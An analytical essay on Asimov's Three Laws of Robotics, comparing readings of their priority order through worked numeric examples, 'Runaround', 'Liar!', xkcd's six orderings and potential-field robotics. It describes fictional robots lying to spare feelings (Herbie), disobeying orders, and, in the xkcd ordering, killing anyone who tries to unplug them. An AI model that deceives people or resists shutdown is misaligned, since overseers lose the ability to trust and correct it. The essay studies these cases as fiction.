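# The Three Laws of Robotics and the conflicts between them

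## The Three Laws and three ways of reading their order

The Three Laws of Robotics are a ranked list of rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) devised for the robots in his science fiction. He first set out all three together in his 1942 short story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people's orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. In the stories, engineers build the laws into every robot's "positronic brain", an imaginary computer of platinum and iridium, and the robot cannot remove them. Asimov wrote about such robots for some fifty years, and in many of his plots a robot behaves strangely or stops working because the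 laws place conflicting demands on it. Roboticists, philosophers and AI researchers have since used the laws to think about whether a ranked list of rules could govern a real machine.

Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment in engineering design and spelled out what the order of the laws requires of a robot. A robot must stop a task, even one a person ordered, if continuing would injure somebody, so nobody can use it as an accomplice in a murder or a suicide. It must let people dismantle it, and apparently must dismantle itself if they tell it to, unless its loss would harm a person. It may defend itself against a human attacker only if it can do so without hurting the attacker.

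Without the inaction clause, which is the second half of the First Law, a robot could always obey that law by standing still. Asimov said he added the clause because of Arthur Hugh Clough's poem "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical version of the Ten Commandments in which the reader must not kill but "needst not strive / officiously to keep alive".

### How the list came about

Asimov (1964), in *The Rest of the Robots*, recalled that he began writing about robots in 1940 because he was bored with the stories he had grown up on. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot", had left magazine writers with one plot, in which somebody builds a robot and it destroys him. Asimov wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers". His first was a nursemaid called Robbie, whose story appeared in September 1940 after John W. Campbell, the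 editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, had turned it down. The story does not mention any laws.

The laws came out of a conversation between Asimov and Campbell on 23 December 1940. Asimov always said that Campbell had formulated them, while Campbell, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, felt that they were already implicit in Asimov's early stories. Asimov's friend Randall Garrett later suggested that the laws were the work of a partnership, and Asimov happily adopted the idea. If Campbell was right, the laws began as a description of how some fictional robots already behaved and then became a specification that later robots had to meet.

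Asimov introduced the Three Laws in stages. "Liar!", published in *Astounding* in May 1941, includes only the First Law. "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue, includes all three, though the engineer who recites them calls them the "Rules of Robotics". When Asimov collected the stories in *I, Robot* (1950), he added the laws to two of the earlier ones. In a 1985 novel, he placed a Zeroth Law, about harm to humanity as a whole, above the First.

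Asimov was not the first writer to give a robot three laws. Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* points to a story by William P. McGivern in the June 1941 *Fantastic Adventures*, in which a robot learns that it must be industrious, efficient and useful. McGivern doesn't rank these requirements, so his robot has no guidance when being useful conflicts with being efficient. Asimov and Campbell added exception clauses that rank the laws.

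### Three readings

The exception clauses specify which law takes priority in a conflict, but not what counts as a conflict or whether a serious breach of a lower law can ever outweigh a slight breach of a higher one. At least three readings of the order answer these questions, and Asimov's fiction gives some support to each.

On the **prohibition reading**, a law rules options out. If X is the set of everything the robot could do, and F1, F2 and F3 are the sets of options that the three laws forbid, the robot may do anything in X that lies in none of the three. The degree of a violation makes no difference, so an option that injures somebody belongs to F1 whether the injury is a bruise or a death. Clarke quotes a remark by Frude, another commentator on the stories, that fits this reading. Frude wrote that because Asimov puts the laws into the circuitry, robots "are physically prevented from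 contravening them".

**Strict ranking** needs amounts. Give every option three numbers: *h* for the harm it brings to people, *d* for the disobedience it involves, and *s* for the damage to the robot itself. The robot compares options on *h* first. It looks at *d* only if the options tie on *h*, and at *s* only if they tie on both. So option *a* beats option *b* in any of these cases:

- h(a) < h(b)
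- h(a) = h(b) and d(a) < d(b)
- h(a) = h(b), d(a) = d(b) and s(a) < s(b)

Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. It is the most natural reading of "except where".

Under **weighting**, every law pulls with a certain strength and the pulls add up. The robot picks the option with the lowest value of

w1·h + w2·d + w3·s

where w1, w2 and w3 are the strengths of the First, Second and Third Laws. A higher law will normally have a bigger weight, but a lower law can still win if enough is at stake under it.

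The idea that the laws are weighted appears in "Runaround" itself. Gregory Powell, one of the two engineers in the story, recites the laws with their exception clauses, then explains that "the different positronic potentials in the brain" resolve any conflict between them. "Potential" is Asimov's word for the strength with which a law acts in a robot's brain at a given moment. Danger sets up a potential that turns the robot back, and an order to go on sets up a bigger one, so the robot goes on. These strengths can vary. A casually worded order sets up a weak potential, and a manufacturer can strengthen the Third Law in an expensive model.

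### One choice under each reading

Suppose an engineer tells a robot to fetch a part from a tank full of corrosive fumes. Nobody's safety depends on the part, so harm to people is zero either way. If the robot refuses (option A), disobedience is 1 and self-damage is 0. If it goes in (option B), disobedience is 0 and self-damage is 5. The units are arbitrary.

Under strict ranking the robot goes into the tank. The options tie on harm and going in is better on obedience, so the robot never considers its own damage. If the Second Law instead has a weight of 4 and the Third a weight of 1, refusing scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4 and going in scores 4 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5. The robot chooses the lower score and stays outside. It does the opposite even though the laws and their order are unchanged, since obedience still counts for four times as much as self-protection.

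Under the prohibition reading, the robot also enters the tank, provided that the exception clauses apply. The Second Law forbids refusing, because the order endangers nobody, and the Third Law gives way to the Second. Without the exceptions, the laws forbid both entering the tank and refusing to.

The weighted robot obeys only if the Second Law's weight is more than five times the Third's. At 6 to 1, refusing carries a penalty of 6 and going in a penalty of 5, so the robot goes in. If the fumes are worse and the damage would be 7, it refuses again. A large enough weight on the Second Law reproduces strict ranking exactly if self-damage has a ceiling and disobedience comes only in whole steps. If self-damage has no ceiling, or if the robot can disobey by arbitrarily small amounts, for instance by dawdling, no finite weight is enough.

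Weighting requires somebody to supply the 4 and the 1, and so to decide how many broken arms one ignored order is worth. Strict ranking avoids that question because it never compares one scale with another, but it lets the smallest difference on the top scale decide the outcome. This is a problem when harm is a matter of risk. Clarke points out that in the stories a robot often cannot act at all without some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how far it may bend the laws to stay within that limit. Under a literal strict ranking, a robot would choose between two routes across a room based on a one-in-a-billion difference in somebody's chance of tripping, regardless of which route its owner asked for. A usable version has to count very small risks as zero, and somebody has to choose the cut-off, just as somebody has to choose the weights.

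The robots of "Runaround" seem to follow a mixture of these readings. Their Second and Third Law potentials oppose each other, and either can be stronger, but the First Law overrides both. When an obsolete robot ignores a direct order so that it can rescue Powell, the narrator says, "You could not beat Rule 1 potential." So a robot in this story compares options on harm first, and then on w2·d + w3·s. With weights of 4 and 1 it would stay out of the tank, but it would go in at once if a person were inside. Asimov did not keep to this scheme. Clarke collects passages from the later novels in which some planets build robots with a Third Law that is "distinctly stronger" relative to the Second, and in which harm by action generally outweighs harm by inaction. He concludes that the force of the laws varies with the robot's programming, circumstances, earlier instructions and experience.

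### How a robot gets stuck

A deadlock is a conflict of duties that stops a robot from finishing any course of action. The robot may circle, waver or break down. The three readings produce deadlocks in different situations.

Under the prohibition reading, a robot is stuck whenever every option leaves somebody hurt, because the First Law has no exception clause. Clarke cites a scene from Robbie's story in which a tractor is about to run down Gloria, the little girl he looks after. Robbie snatches her up at full speed and knocks the breath out of her. A flat prohibition would rule out both grabbing her, which hurts her slightly, and standing still, which would let the tractor hit her. Clarke takes the scene to show a robot judging which harm is smaller. That seems right, but a robot can only do this if its First Law takes the amount of harm into account, and the printed wording doesn't include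 this.

Under strict ranking, a robot gets stuck only when its best options tie at every level. In Clarke's example, two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one, so the options tie on harm. If one of them shouts an order, obedience may break the tie. If neither speaks, but reaching one of them would do more damage to the robot's joints, self-preservation breaks it. This makes deadlock rare, but it also means that minor damage to the robot can decide who lives. Contradictory orders from two people with equal authority can produce the same sort of tie under the Second Law.

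Weighting the laws can produce a tie between very different options. If the Second Law has a weight of 5 in the tank example, both options score exactly 5, even though one leaves the robot undamaged and the engineer angry, while the other obeys the order and ruins the robot's arm. An exact tie is unlikely in a single choice. It is much easier to reach when the pulls of the laws change as the robot moves, as in "Runaround", where the robot Speedy circles a pool at the distance where an order and a danger cancel out.

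One remedy is a tie-break, a rule such as a random choice that picks an option when the laws favour none. Clarke thinks that robots under such laws would have to recognise a deadlock and then choose arbitrarily, and he quotes a later Asimov novel in which an advanced robot does so "in a completely unpredictable way". This works for a tie under strict ranking and for a one-off tie under weighting. It doesn't help a robot under the prohibition reading, because that robot has no permitted options to choose from. Telling it to take the least bad option would help, but that requires measuring how bad each option is, so the robot would then be following one of the other two readings.

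### Six possible orders

In December 2015 the cartoonist Randall Munroe asked why the laws come in the order they do. His xkcd cartoon *The Three Laws of Robotics* shortens them to "Don't harm humans", "Obey orders" and "Protect yourself", and goes through all six possible orders. This table comes from the transcript in Explain xkcd's *1613*, a reader-written commentary on the cartoon.

| Order, from the top | What Munroe puts beside it | His label |
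|---|---|---|
| Don't harm, obey, protect yourself | A note to see Asimov's stories | Balanced world |
| Don't harm, protect yourself, obey | A Mars rover laughs off an order to explore, because it would die | Frustrating world |
| Obey, don't harm, protect yourself | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |
| Obey, protect yourself, don't harm | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |
| Protect yourself, don't harm, obey | A factory robot will build cars but will vaporize anyone who tries to unplug it | Terrifying standoff |
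| Protect yourself, obey, don't harm | Robots at war | Killbot hellscape |

The three commands are the same in every row, so the order alone accounts for the difference between an uncooperative rover and a war. The relative order of "obey" and "don't harm" matters most. The result is a hellscape whenever "obey" ranks above "don't harm", and something milder otherwise. The position of self-protection matters less, but it determines whether the milder result is a balanced world, a frustrating one or a standoff.

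The hellscapes in the cartoon depend on people as well as robots. A robot that will kill on command is dangerous because somebody will eventually give the command. Explain xkcd openly assumes that, given human nature, this is only a matter of time. The joke in the top row is that Munroe draws no happy scene for the correct order, and just refers the reader to several decades of stories about things going wrong under it.

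In the cartoon, Munroe also assumes a strict ranking, without which there would not be exactly six cases. With weights, each ratio between them is a separate case. In the tank example, a robot with Munroe's second order, which puts self-protection above obedience, refuses to go in, as did the robot with weights of 4 and 1. If the damage is reduced from 5 to 3, the weighted robot scores 4 for refusing and 3 for going in, so it obeys. The robot with the second order still refuses, and would do so even if the only damage were a scratch. The weighted robot belongs in none of Munroe's six worlds, because it acts as if it were in the first when the danger is small and in the second when the danger is large.

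### Asimov on his own laws

Asimov liked to say that the laws were not very original. In *The Rest of the Robots* he pointed out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and that a robot is "simply another artifact". In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he asked that a robot meet "certain safety standards" like any other machine. In another essay he claimed that all tools follow the laws implicitly: a tool must be safe to use, must do its job unless that would endanger the user, and must stay in one piece unless its use or the user's safety requires it to break. He thought the laws were "obvious from the start" and that he had only put them into short sentences. His character Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, says that a decent person also avoids hurting others, does what a doctor or a teacher tells him, and looks after himself.

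The comparison with tools works up to a point. A fuse melts to protect a house and the people in it, and the First and Third Laws likewise require a robot to put human safety before its own existence. But the fuse's manufacturer decided in advance how much current would melt it, so no judgment is needed when the current rises. Asimov's robots face situations their makers didn't foresee, and they have to decide on the spot how words like "harm" and "order" apply.

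Asimov wrote that the laws held "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed for his magazine stories, and that he was relieved he could always find a new angle in their sixty-one words. He made his characters Powell and Mike Donovan field testers of experimental robots, so their work often involved those conflicts. When Powell recites the laws in "Runaround", the two are on Mercury, trying to work out why their robot will neither finish its errand nor come back.

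## "Runaround": a robot circling between an order and its own safety

Asimov set the story in 2015. Powell and Donovan have come to Mercury to report on reopening a mining station that has stood empty for ten years. On their first day they find that the station's photocell banks, their only protection from the sun's heat, are failing. To repair the banks they need a kilogram of selenium, which lies in pools on the sunlit side of the planet, where their suits would protect them for only about twenty minutes. Donovan sends Speedy, robot SPD 13, to the nearest pool, seventeen miles away.

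Five hours later Speedy has not come back. Radio carries no more than two miles on the sunlit side, but Donovan can still pick up a signal from the robot's body that shows its position. He has plotted its positions on a map for two hours, and they form a rough circle around the pool. Speedy has gone round it four times in that time.

The men ride out on two huge, obsolete robots that will not move without a person on their shoulders. Speedy comes towards them, lurching from side to side. Powell orders him over, but he stops, proposes a game of catch, recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away. Donovan concludes Speedy is drunk.

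### Powell's explanation

Powell notices that the ground glitters with crystals that must have formed from a very hot liquid. He takes this as a sign of volcanic activity and infers that gas, including carbon monoxide, is seeping out near the pool. Carbon monoxide combines with iron to form a volatile compound, and robots are mostly iron, so the gas corrodes them. The danger to Speedy grows as he gets closer to the selenium.

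Powell then asks Donovan exactly what he told the robot. Donovan had said that they needed some selenium, named the place and added "Go get it." He put no urgency into the order because he thought the errand was routine, so it set up only a weak Second Law potential. Speedy's Third Law potential was unusually strong. An SPD robot is "as expensive as a battleship", and the manufacturer had said in its advance notices for the model that it had strengthened the law.

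At a certain distance from the pool, the two potentials are equal. If Speedy goes closer, the danger drives him back, and if he retreats, the order drives him forward. Powell says Speedy is therefore following "the locus of all points of potential equilibrium", which is a circle. He guesses that the balance has also made Speedy act drunk by upsetting half the pathways in his brain.

### A model of the circle

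Asimov gives no formulas, so the simple ones below, in arbitrary units, are invented to show how his mechanism could work.

Let *r* be Speedy's distance from the pool. Suppose that the order pulls him inwards with a constant strength of 4, and that the danger pushes him outwards with a strength of 100/(r² + 4). The push is 25 at the pool itself and fades with distance. The two balance when

100/(r² + 4) = 4, so r² = 21 and r ≈ 4.6.

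Speedy returns to this distance from either side. At r = 8 the push away from the danger is only about 1.5, which is weaker than the pull of the order, so he moves in, while at r = 3 the push is about 7.7, which is stronger than the pull, so he moves out.

Changing either the order or the Third Law can remove the balance point:

| Strength of the order | Push from the danger | Push at the pool | What Speedy does |
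|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (casual) | 100/(r² + 4) (strengthened Third Law) | 25 | Stops at r ≈ 4.6 |
| 30 (emphatic) | 100/(r² + 4) (strengthened Third Law) | 25 | Reaches the pool |
| 4 (casual) | 12/(r² + 4) (ordinary Third Law) | 3 | Reaches the pool |
| 30 (emphatic) | 12/(r² + 4) (ordinary Third Law) | 3 | Reaches the pool |

The deadlock needs both the weak order and the strengthened Third Law. With an order of strength 10, Speedy would still have stopped at r ≈ 2.4, closer to the selenium but short of it. To reach the selenium, he would need an order stronger than 25, the strength of the push at the pool itself.

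The model explains where Speedy stops approaching, but not why he keeps running. It includes no sideways force, so he should walk straight in to 4.6 and stand there. Any small sideways push would send him round the circle, because nothing at that distance resists sideways movement. His drunken lurch might provide that push, although Powell never makes the connection.

### Oxalic acid, and a man in the sun

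Speedy is not taking orders, so the men can't strengthen the Second Law potential. Donovan suggests increasing the danger instead. The station's laboratory has oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. The men spend hours fetching jars of it, and their robots throw two jars so that they break behind Speedy. He backs away from the fumes and then canters towards the men, and for a moment Powell thinks the plan has worked. Then Speedy slows, turns and drifts back to his circle.

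In the story the acid lands on one side of Speedy, but suppose for simplicity that it doubles the danger everywhere. The push becomes 200/(r² + 4), which balances an order of strength 4 at r ≈ 6.8, so Speedy moves out from 4.6 to 6.8 and stops. As the gas disperses, the balance point moves back to 4.6 and he follows it. Donovan wants to fetch more acid, but even sixteen times the original danger would only move the balance point out to about 20. Powell realises that he and Donovan "can only change the position of balance" as long as they work on the two lower laws.

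Powell decides to use the First Law. He rides out towards Speedy, who begins to back away when Powell is three hundred yards off. Powell gets down and walks on until he can no longer return to the shade in time, either on foot or on the old robot. He calls out that the sun will kill him. Speedy takes one step forward, stops and starts a song from *Iolanthe*. Powell calls again that he is dying, and this time Speedy seizes him and carries him to safety, apologising and asking what he himself is doing there.

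In the model, the combined push or pull of the Second and Third Laws on Speedy is never stronger than 21, which is the push of 25 at the pool minus the order's pull of 4. A First Law pull towards Powell of more than 21 would therefore move Speedy from anywhere on the plain. The gas disperses, but this pull would not weaken over time, since Powell's danger increases with every minute he stays in the sun.

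Speedy's hesitation is harder to interpret. Powell had told Donovan that the Second and Third Laws "can't stand against" the First, and if that is literally true, Speedy should have come at once. Perhaps his muddled brain was slow to recognise the danger, or perhaps First Law potential grows with the danger and had to become large enough to override the other two Laws. The text allows either reading, and Powell was not certain that the plan would work on a robot in that state.

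Donovan then sends Speedy for selenium again, this time to a different pool, telling him to get it "at all cost". Speedy is back in forty-two minutes and three seconds. Because both the order and the pool changed, his success doesn't show that a more forceful order would have got him through the gas at the first pool.

### What the wording required

If the laws were a strict ranking, Speedy should have gone into the pool, just as the robot in the earlier example had to enter the tank of fumes. Donovan had ordered him to fetch the selenium, and as far as Speedy knew, nobody would come to harm whether he did or not.

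If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would never turn round, because at every point on his route a step towards the pool obeys the order better than a step away from it. He turns round because the laws in his brain are weighted, so the danger from the gas outweighs the order near the pool but not far from it. The manufacturer changed which law prevailed in practice without changing the wording of any of them.

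The manufacturer had a reason to strengthen Speedy's Third Law. Under a strict ranking of the laws, a robot as expensive as a battleship would walk into corrosive gas for a casual order as readily as for a desperate one. Strict ranking might not have saved the men either. Speedy was limping after some hours at the edge of the gas, and Asimov doesn't say how long he would have lasted at the centre. If the gas had destroyed him there, Powell and Donovan would have lost the only robot able to fetch the selenium.

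Weighting alone does not produce a loop either. Suppose Speedy had compared whole plans using the weights from the tank example, 4 for disobedience and 1 for damage. Going home without the selenium scores 4 for disobedience and nothing for damage. Circling the pool scores the same 4 plus whatever damage the gas does, so it is always worse than going home, and a robot that compared the two would never choose it. It would fetch the selenium if the expected damage was below 4, and otherwise go home, where it could tell the men about the gas. Speedy gets stuck because he responds to the pull of each law at the spot where he is standing and does not predict where those pulls will lead him.

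Speedy also did not know that the men would die without the selenium. If Donovan had told him, the First Law's inaction clause would have applied to the errand, and he would have gone in regardless of his price. No ranking or set of weights could have made up for the missing fact, because a robot can apply the laws only to what it knows.

It is a little odd that the men never try telling Speedy that their lives are in danger, since they get close enough for him to hear them and a radio message is safer than a walk in the sun. Asimov may have thought that a death several days away would set up a weaker potential than a man burning in front of the robot. Powell's wording hints at this, since he says that a robot can't "see" a human come to harm through its own inaction. If so, even the First Law would vary in strength in Speedy's brain.

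Retellings often omit this detail. Vanderbilt University Libraries, in a note on a copy of *I, Robot*, describes a conflict between preserving human life and preserving the robot's own existence. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve robot behaviour, includes a question based on the story in which the robot knows that the element it must fetch is "vital for the survival of the human crew". The possible answers include retreating for good, pressing on through the danger and examining its own programming. With that phrase added, the First Law requires the robot to press on.

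### Robots that steer by attraction and repulsion

Some real robots move much as Powell describes. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, treated a robot arm's target as an "attractive pole" and the obstacles around it as surfaces that repel it. A computer adds up these imaginary forces and moves the arm accordingly. Khatib demonstrated the method on a PUMA 560, an industrial arm, which avoided moving obstacles in real time using a camera. He also put repelling barriers at the limits of each joint's travel to stop the arm from bending too far, a modest, working version of a Third Law potential.

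Khatib already knew that such a robot could get stuck. In cluttered surroundings the field can have local minima, points other than the goal that are lower than everything around them. He wrote that these can lead to "a stable positioning of the robot before reaching its goal". He attributed this to the method's "local perspective", since the robot responds only to the forces at its current position. He proposed a separate planner to work out the general route and give the robot a series of intermediate goals.

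Three years later, Arkin's *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* used a variant of the method to combine several behaviours in one real vehicle. The behaviours ran at the same time, and each contributed to the vehicle's movement. The vehicle weighted its behaviours as the robot in "Runaround" weights its laws.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, used forces very similar to those in the model of Speedy. A constant force pulled their robot towards its target, and each obstacle on its map pushed it away with a force that fell with the square of the distance. The robot, CARMEL, weighed about 125 kilograms and could travel at 0.8 metres per second. For these experiments, the researchers switched off its sensors and entered the obstacles on its map by hand to make each run exactly repeatable.

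They found four problems that they thought no version of the method could avoid. A robot could get trapped, for instance inside a U-shaped obstacle, and keep repeating the same movements. It could fail to go through a doorway because the repulsion from the two sides combined to push it straight back. The other two problems were weaving beside an obstacle and weaving between two walls. In one run, a gap in a wall set CARMEL swinging from side to side. In another, one wall of a narrow corridor jutted out slightly, and the swings grew until the robot crashed.

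Koren and Borenstein traced the weaving to delay. CARMEL took a reading every 0.065 seconds and its steering had a lag of about 0.3 seconds, so at full speed it travelled some 29 centimetres before a correction took effect. Their condition for steady movement beside an obstacle is

N × V × (τ + T) < 1

where *V* is the robot's speed, *τ* the steering lag and *T* the time between readings. *N* measures how sharply the forces change, and it rises steeply as the robot gets closer to the obstacle. A fast, heavy robot near a wall is the likeliest to weave. Koren and Borenstein complained that other researchers missed the problem because they worked with simulations or very slow robots, and they abandoned potential fields for a method of their own.

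CARMEL's weaving looks like Speedy's stagger but has a different cause. CARMEL overshot a balance that it could have kept by reacting faster or travelling more slowly. Slowing Speedy down would leave him just as far from the selenium.

Traps remain a standard topic in robotics. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain that the forces in a potential field can cancel at a point that is not the goal, so the robot may fail to find a path even when there is one. They suggest a small random "jiggle", which may free the robot, or a field designed to have no such traps, although this takes a lot of computation and is generally feasible only in simple surroundings. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* gives one such design, for surroundings that the robot already knows. Gammelli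 and colleagues recommend potential fields for quickly avoiding nearby obstacles, but not for planning a whole route.

Another remedy is to reshape the field. Baziyad, Al Shohna and Rabie (2025), in *The Bulldozer Technique*, divide the map into blocks and raise any that are lower than all eight of their neighbours, repeating the process until the goal is the only low point left. They report that this worked on a physical robot in increasingly complicated maps. They also describe earlier methods that wait until a robot is trapped and then sharply increase the repulsion to push it out.

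Donovan's oxalic acid is the same idea, but it fails on Mercury. A shove can help a robot stuck behind a wall because the robot may land somewhere with a clear way round. Speedy has no such route, since the gas surrounds his goal on every side. A sideways push would not help him either. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds a small force at right angles to the usual ones to help a robot slip past obstacles. In the model of Speedy, that force would send him round and round the pool.

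The closest match to Speedy's problem is in *New potential functions for mobile robot path planning* (Ge and Cui, 2000), which studies goals that a robot cannot reach because an obstacle is close to them. The paper proposes a repulsion that also depends on the robot's distance from its goal, so that the obstacle no longer keeps the robot away. This makes sense when the goal itself is safe, but Speedy's goal is in the gas. Reducing the repulsion there would get him to the selenium only by making him disregard damage that is really happening. The Third Law as written requires him to do this when there is an order to obey.

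Somebody also has to notice that the robot is stuck. *GO-Flock* (2025), a paper on groups of robots that move together, points out that in many methods, a robot changes its potential function after it gets stuck and recognises this. Some methods also rely on the continued movement of nearby robots to disturb the field. Speedy never recognises that he is stuck. Powell works it out from the dots on Donovan's map, then disturbs the field by walking into it.

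### What commentators draw from the story

Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) retells "Runaround" and argues that many of Asimov's stories show how hard the laws are to apply, because harm has no universal definition and a robot may struggle to weigh harms to different people. That is true of several stories, but it doesn't explain "Runaround", where Speedy understands the order, the gas is dangerous, and no question of harm to a person comes up until Powell steps into the sun. The article also describes Speedy as caught between "conflicting orders", but he had only one order and a strong instinct to protect himself.

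*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) comes closer, treating much of *I, Robot* as a study of how changing a rule's strength or position has unintended consequences. "Runaround" is a clear example of changing a rule's strength. Strengthening the Third Law in the SPD models was a sensible precaution on its own, and so was Donovan's habit of giving robots routine orders without special emphasis.

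In an article in The Conversation for the story's seventy-fifth anniversary, the British philosopher Tom Sorell wrote that the adventurers put themselves in danger and tell Speedy they will die if he does not get the selenium, which "straightens out Speedy's priorities". In Asimov's text, only Powell goes out, and he pleads with Speedy to save him from the sun without mentioning the selenium. Speedy breaks off the errand to save Powell, as the First Law requires, and resumes it after a new order.

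Sorell's argument does not depend on this detail. He thinks the laws do not apply clearly to the jobs real robots do. A military drone that kills attackers to save its own side's citizens both follows the First Law and breaks it. It is also unclear who is responsible for the deaths. The drone's human controller may be, but the laws are addressed only to robots, so a human cannot break them.

Sorell's other example is a robot that helps an elderly person live independently. Falls are an everyday hazard after 65, and someone may reasonably prefer that risk to constant monitoring. A robot that let its owner go for a steep walk would break the inaction clause. Sorell thinks it should let them go, and should not inform on them, as long as a competent adult has made the decision and any injury is likely to be minor. This is an objection to the content of the First Law, so neither strict ranking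 nor different weights would answer it. A lower weight on harm would make the robot more willing to let its owner fall, whether or not the owner had chosen the risk.

Powell faces a version of this problem himself. He is a competent adult who has decided to risk his life. When the old robot sets out to rescue him, he orders it to stay away because at four miles an hour it cannot get him to the shade in time. The robot keeps coming, and Powell wears himself out trying to avoid it. The First Law makes it respond to his danger regardless of his reasons or whether the rescue could succeed. Sorell's rule would not help him, because it covers only minor injuries and Powell is risking death.

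## "Liar!" and The Robots of Dawn: a robot facing two equal harms

Powell could free Speedy because the First Law outranked the two laws that held him. When the First Law conflicts with itself, the early stories have no higher law to settle the conflict. The clearest example is "Liar!", which Asimov wrote before "Runaround". In his preface to *The Caves of Steel*, he recalled that he and Campbell began putting the laws into words while discussing his idea for the story's mind-reading robot.

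That robot became RB-34, or Herbie, who can read minds because of a mistake U. S. Robots made while assembling him. Nobody at the company knows what the mistake was. In the text that Asimov (1950) printed in *I, Robot*, the people looking for it are Alfred Lanning, the elderly director; Peter Bogert, a mathematician who wants Lanning's job; Milton Ashe, a younger colleague; and Susan Calvin.

### What Herbie tells people

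Calvin is thirty-eight, in love with Ashe and sure that he could never love her. Herbie tells her that Ashe does love her. She remembers a pretty girl who visited Ashe at the plant, and Herbie says the girl is Ashe's first cousin. Bogert shows Herbie some mathematics that Lanning has rejected. Herbie finds no mistake in it, and adds that Lanning has already resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. When Lanning sets Herbie to work on the same problem, Herbie reaches Lanning's conclusion instead. Lanning asks him what went wrong in the assembly, and Herbie says he doesn't know.

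Then Ashe tells Calvin that he is marrying the girl. Bogert, who thinks he is about to become director, defies Lanning, and Lanning suspends him. Calvin, Bogert and Lanning confront Herbie. Calvin gets Bogert to recite the First Law and asks him what kind of harm it covers. "Any kind," he says. She asks whether that includes hurt feelings, a deflated ego and blasted hopes. Herbie can see these in people's minds, so he has been giving everybody the answers they wanted to hear.

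Herbie knows things that other robots don't, so the First Law forbids him far more, although its wording is the same. Missing information mattered in Speedy's case too, since he kept circling partly because there was a fact he didn't know. Clarke points out that any robot aware of human feelings would also have to count psychological harm as injury. He quotes a later Asimov novel in which even rebuffing a friendly gesture counts as an injury.

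Counting hurt feelings as harm doesn't by itself lead to lying, though. Suppose the truth about Ashe would hurt Calvin by 5 immediately, while the lie would hurt her by 0 immediately and by 12 when she finds out. A robot that counted all the harm would tell the truth, but Herbie compares only 5 with 0. When Calvin learns the truth and stumbles into his room in shock, he tells her that she is dreaming, another lie that does no immediate harm. He responds to immediate harm much as Speedy responds to the pull of the Laws at his current position.

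According to a passage Clarke quotes from *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), a robot should choose truth over untruth if both would do roughly equal harm. This rule would not have stopped Herbie from lying, because in his short-sighted judgment the harms were never roughly equal.

### Calvin's dilemma

Herbie's method works while people come to him one at a time. It fails when Lanning and Bogert face him together and Lanning asks, "Have I resigned?" Either answer will hurt one of them. Herbie gives the faintest shake of his head, says nothing more, and survives the conflict.

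Calvin then asks Herbie where the assembly went wrong, which he really does know. He says he can't tell her, because Lanning and Bogert don't want the solution from him. They insist that they do. He replies that he can see deeper into their minds, and that losing face to a machine would hurt them. Lanning offers to leave so that Herbie can tell Calvin alone, but Herbie says the men would still know where the answer came from. Calvin points out that they want the solution, so withholding it hurts them too. She walks towards him, repeating that he mustn't tell them and that he must, until he screams and collapses, and he never speaks again.

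| What Herbie could do | Whom it hurts | Why the First Law forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Lanning and Bogert the solution | Both, because a machine has beaten them | He injures them by acting |
| Tell only Calvin | Both, because they will know it came from him | He injures them by acting |
| Say nothing | Both, because they want the solution and know he has it | He lets them come to harm through inaction |

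If Herbie denied knowing the solution, as he did to Lanning earlier, he would only add a lie to the last row, because Calvin has already told the men that he knows it.

If the First Law is an absolute prohibition, the ranking of the laws doesn't resolve Herbie's conflict, because the First Law has no exception clause. Calvin orders him to speak, but the Second Law doesn't require a robot to obey an order that would hurt somebody.

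If the First Law depends on the amount of harm, a strict ranking of the Laws would have saved Herbie. He would speak if speaking hurt the men less than silence, and keep quiet if it hurt them more. If the two hurts were exactly equal, Calvin's order would break the tie and he would speak. But Calvin never mentions amounts in her argument. In her chant, any hurt at all means "you mustn't". Robbie hurt Gloria slightly to save her from the tractor, so he and Herbie can't be following the same version of the First Law.

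The story also supports a different explanation of Herbie's breakdown. He begs Calvin to close her mind because it is "full of pain and frustration and hate". He caused that pain and can't undo it, and she is coming closer. If this is what destroys him, choosing a better option from the table would not have saved him.

Either way, the breakdown doesn't spare the men any harm. Herbie never tells them the solution, so the result is the same as in the last row of the table. Whenever a robot freezes when it could have helped, it has in effect chosen inaction, which the second half of the First Law forbids.

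The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* describes the early robot stories as conundrums in which Asimov probed the laws for loopholes "in lawyerly fashion". In most of them, somebody solves the conundrum and the robot goes back to work. In "Liar!", Calvin solves it early, then uses it against Herbie. When Lanning accuses her of breaking the robot on purpose, she says he deserved it.

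### From collapse to strain

In Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, published as a book in 1957, conflict between the laws comes in degrees. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks human and works with the detective Elijah Baley, explains that acting against one law in support of another overloads circuits in a robot's brain, which affects it much as pain would affect a person. His example is a forceful order to let a human do the robot's job. The robot can obey, but doing so overloads some of its circuits.

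The novel also includes a complete breakdown. TV Tropes, a reader-written catalogue of plot devices, describes a robot at the murder scene that has broken down over a violation of the First Law and keeps repeating the victim's last words. Unlike Herbie, this robot has nothing left to choose between, because the victim is already dead, so no rule for choosing could help it. There might be a case for building robots that shut down after such a severe failure, since they may not be safe to keep running, but here the shutdown also ruins a witness.

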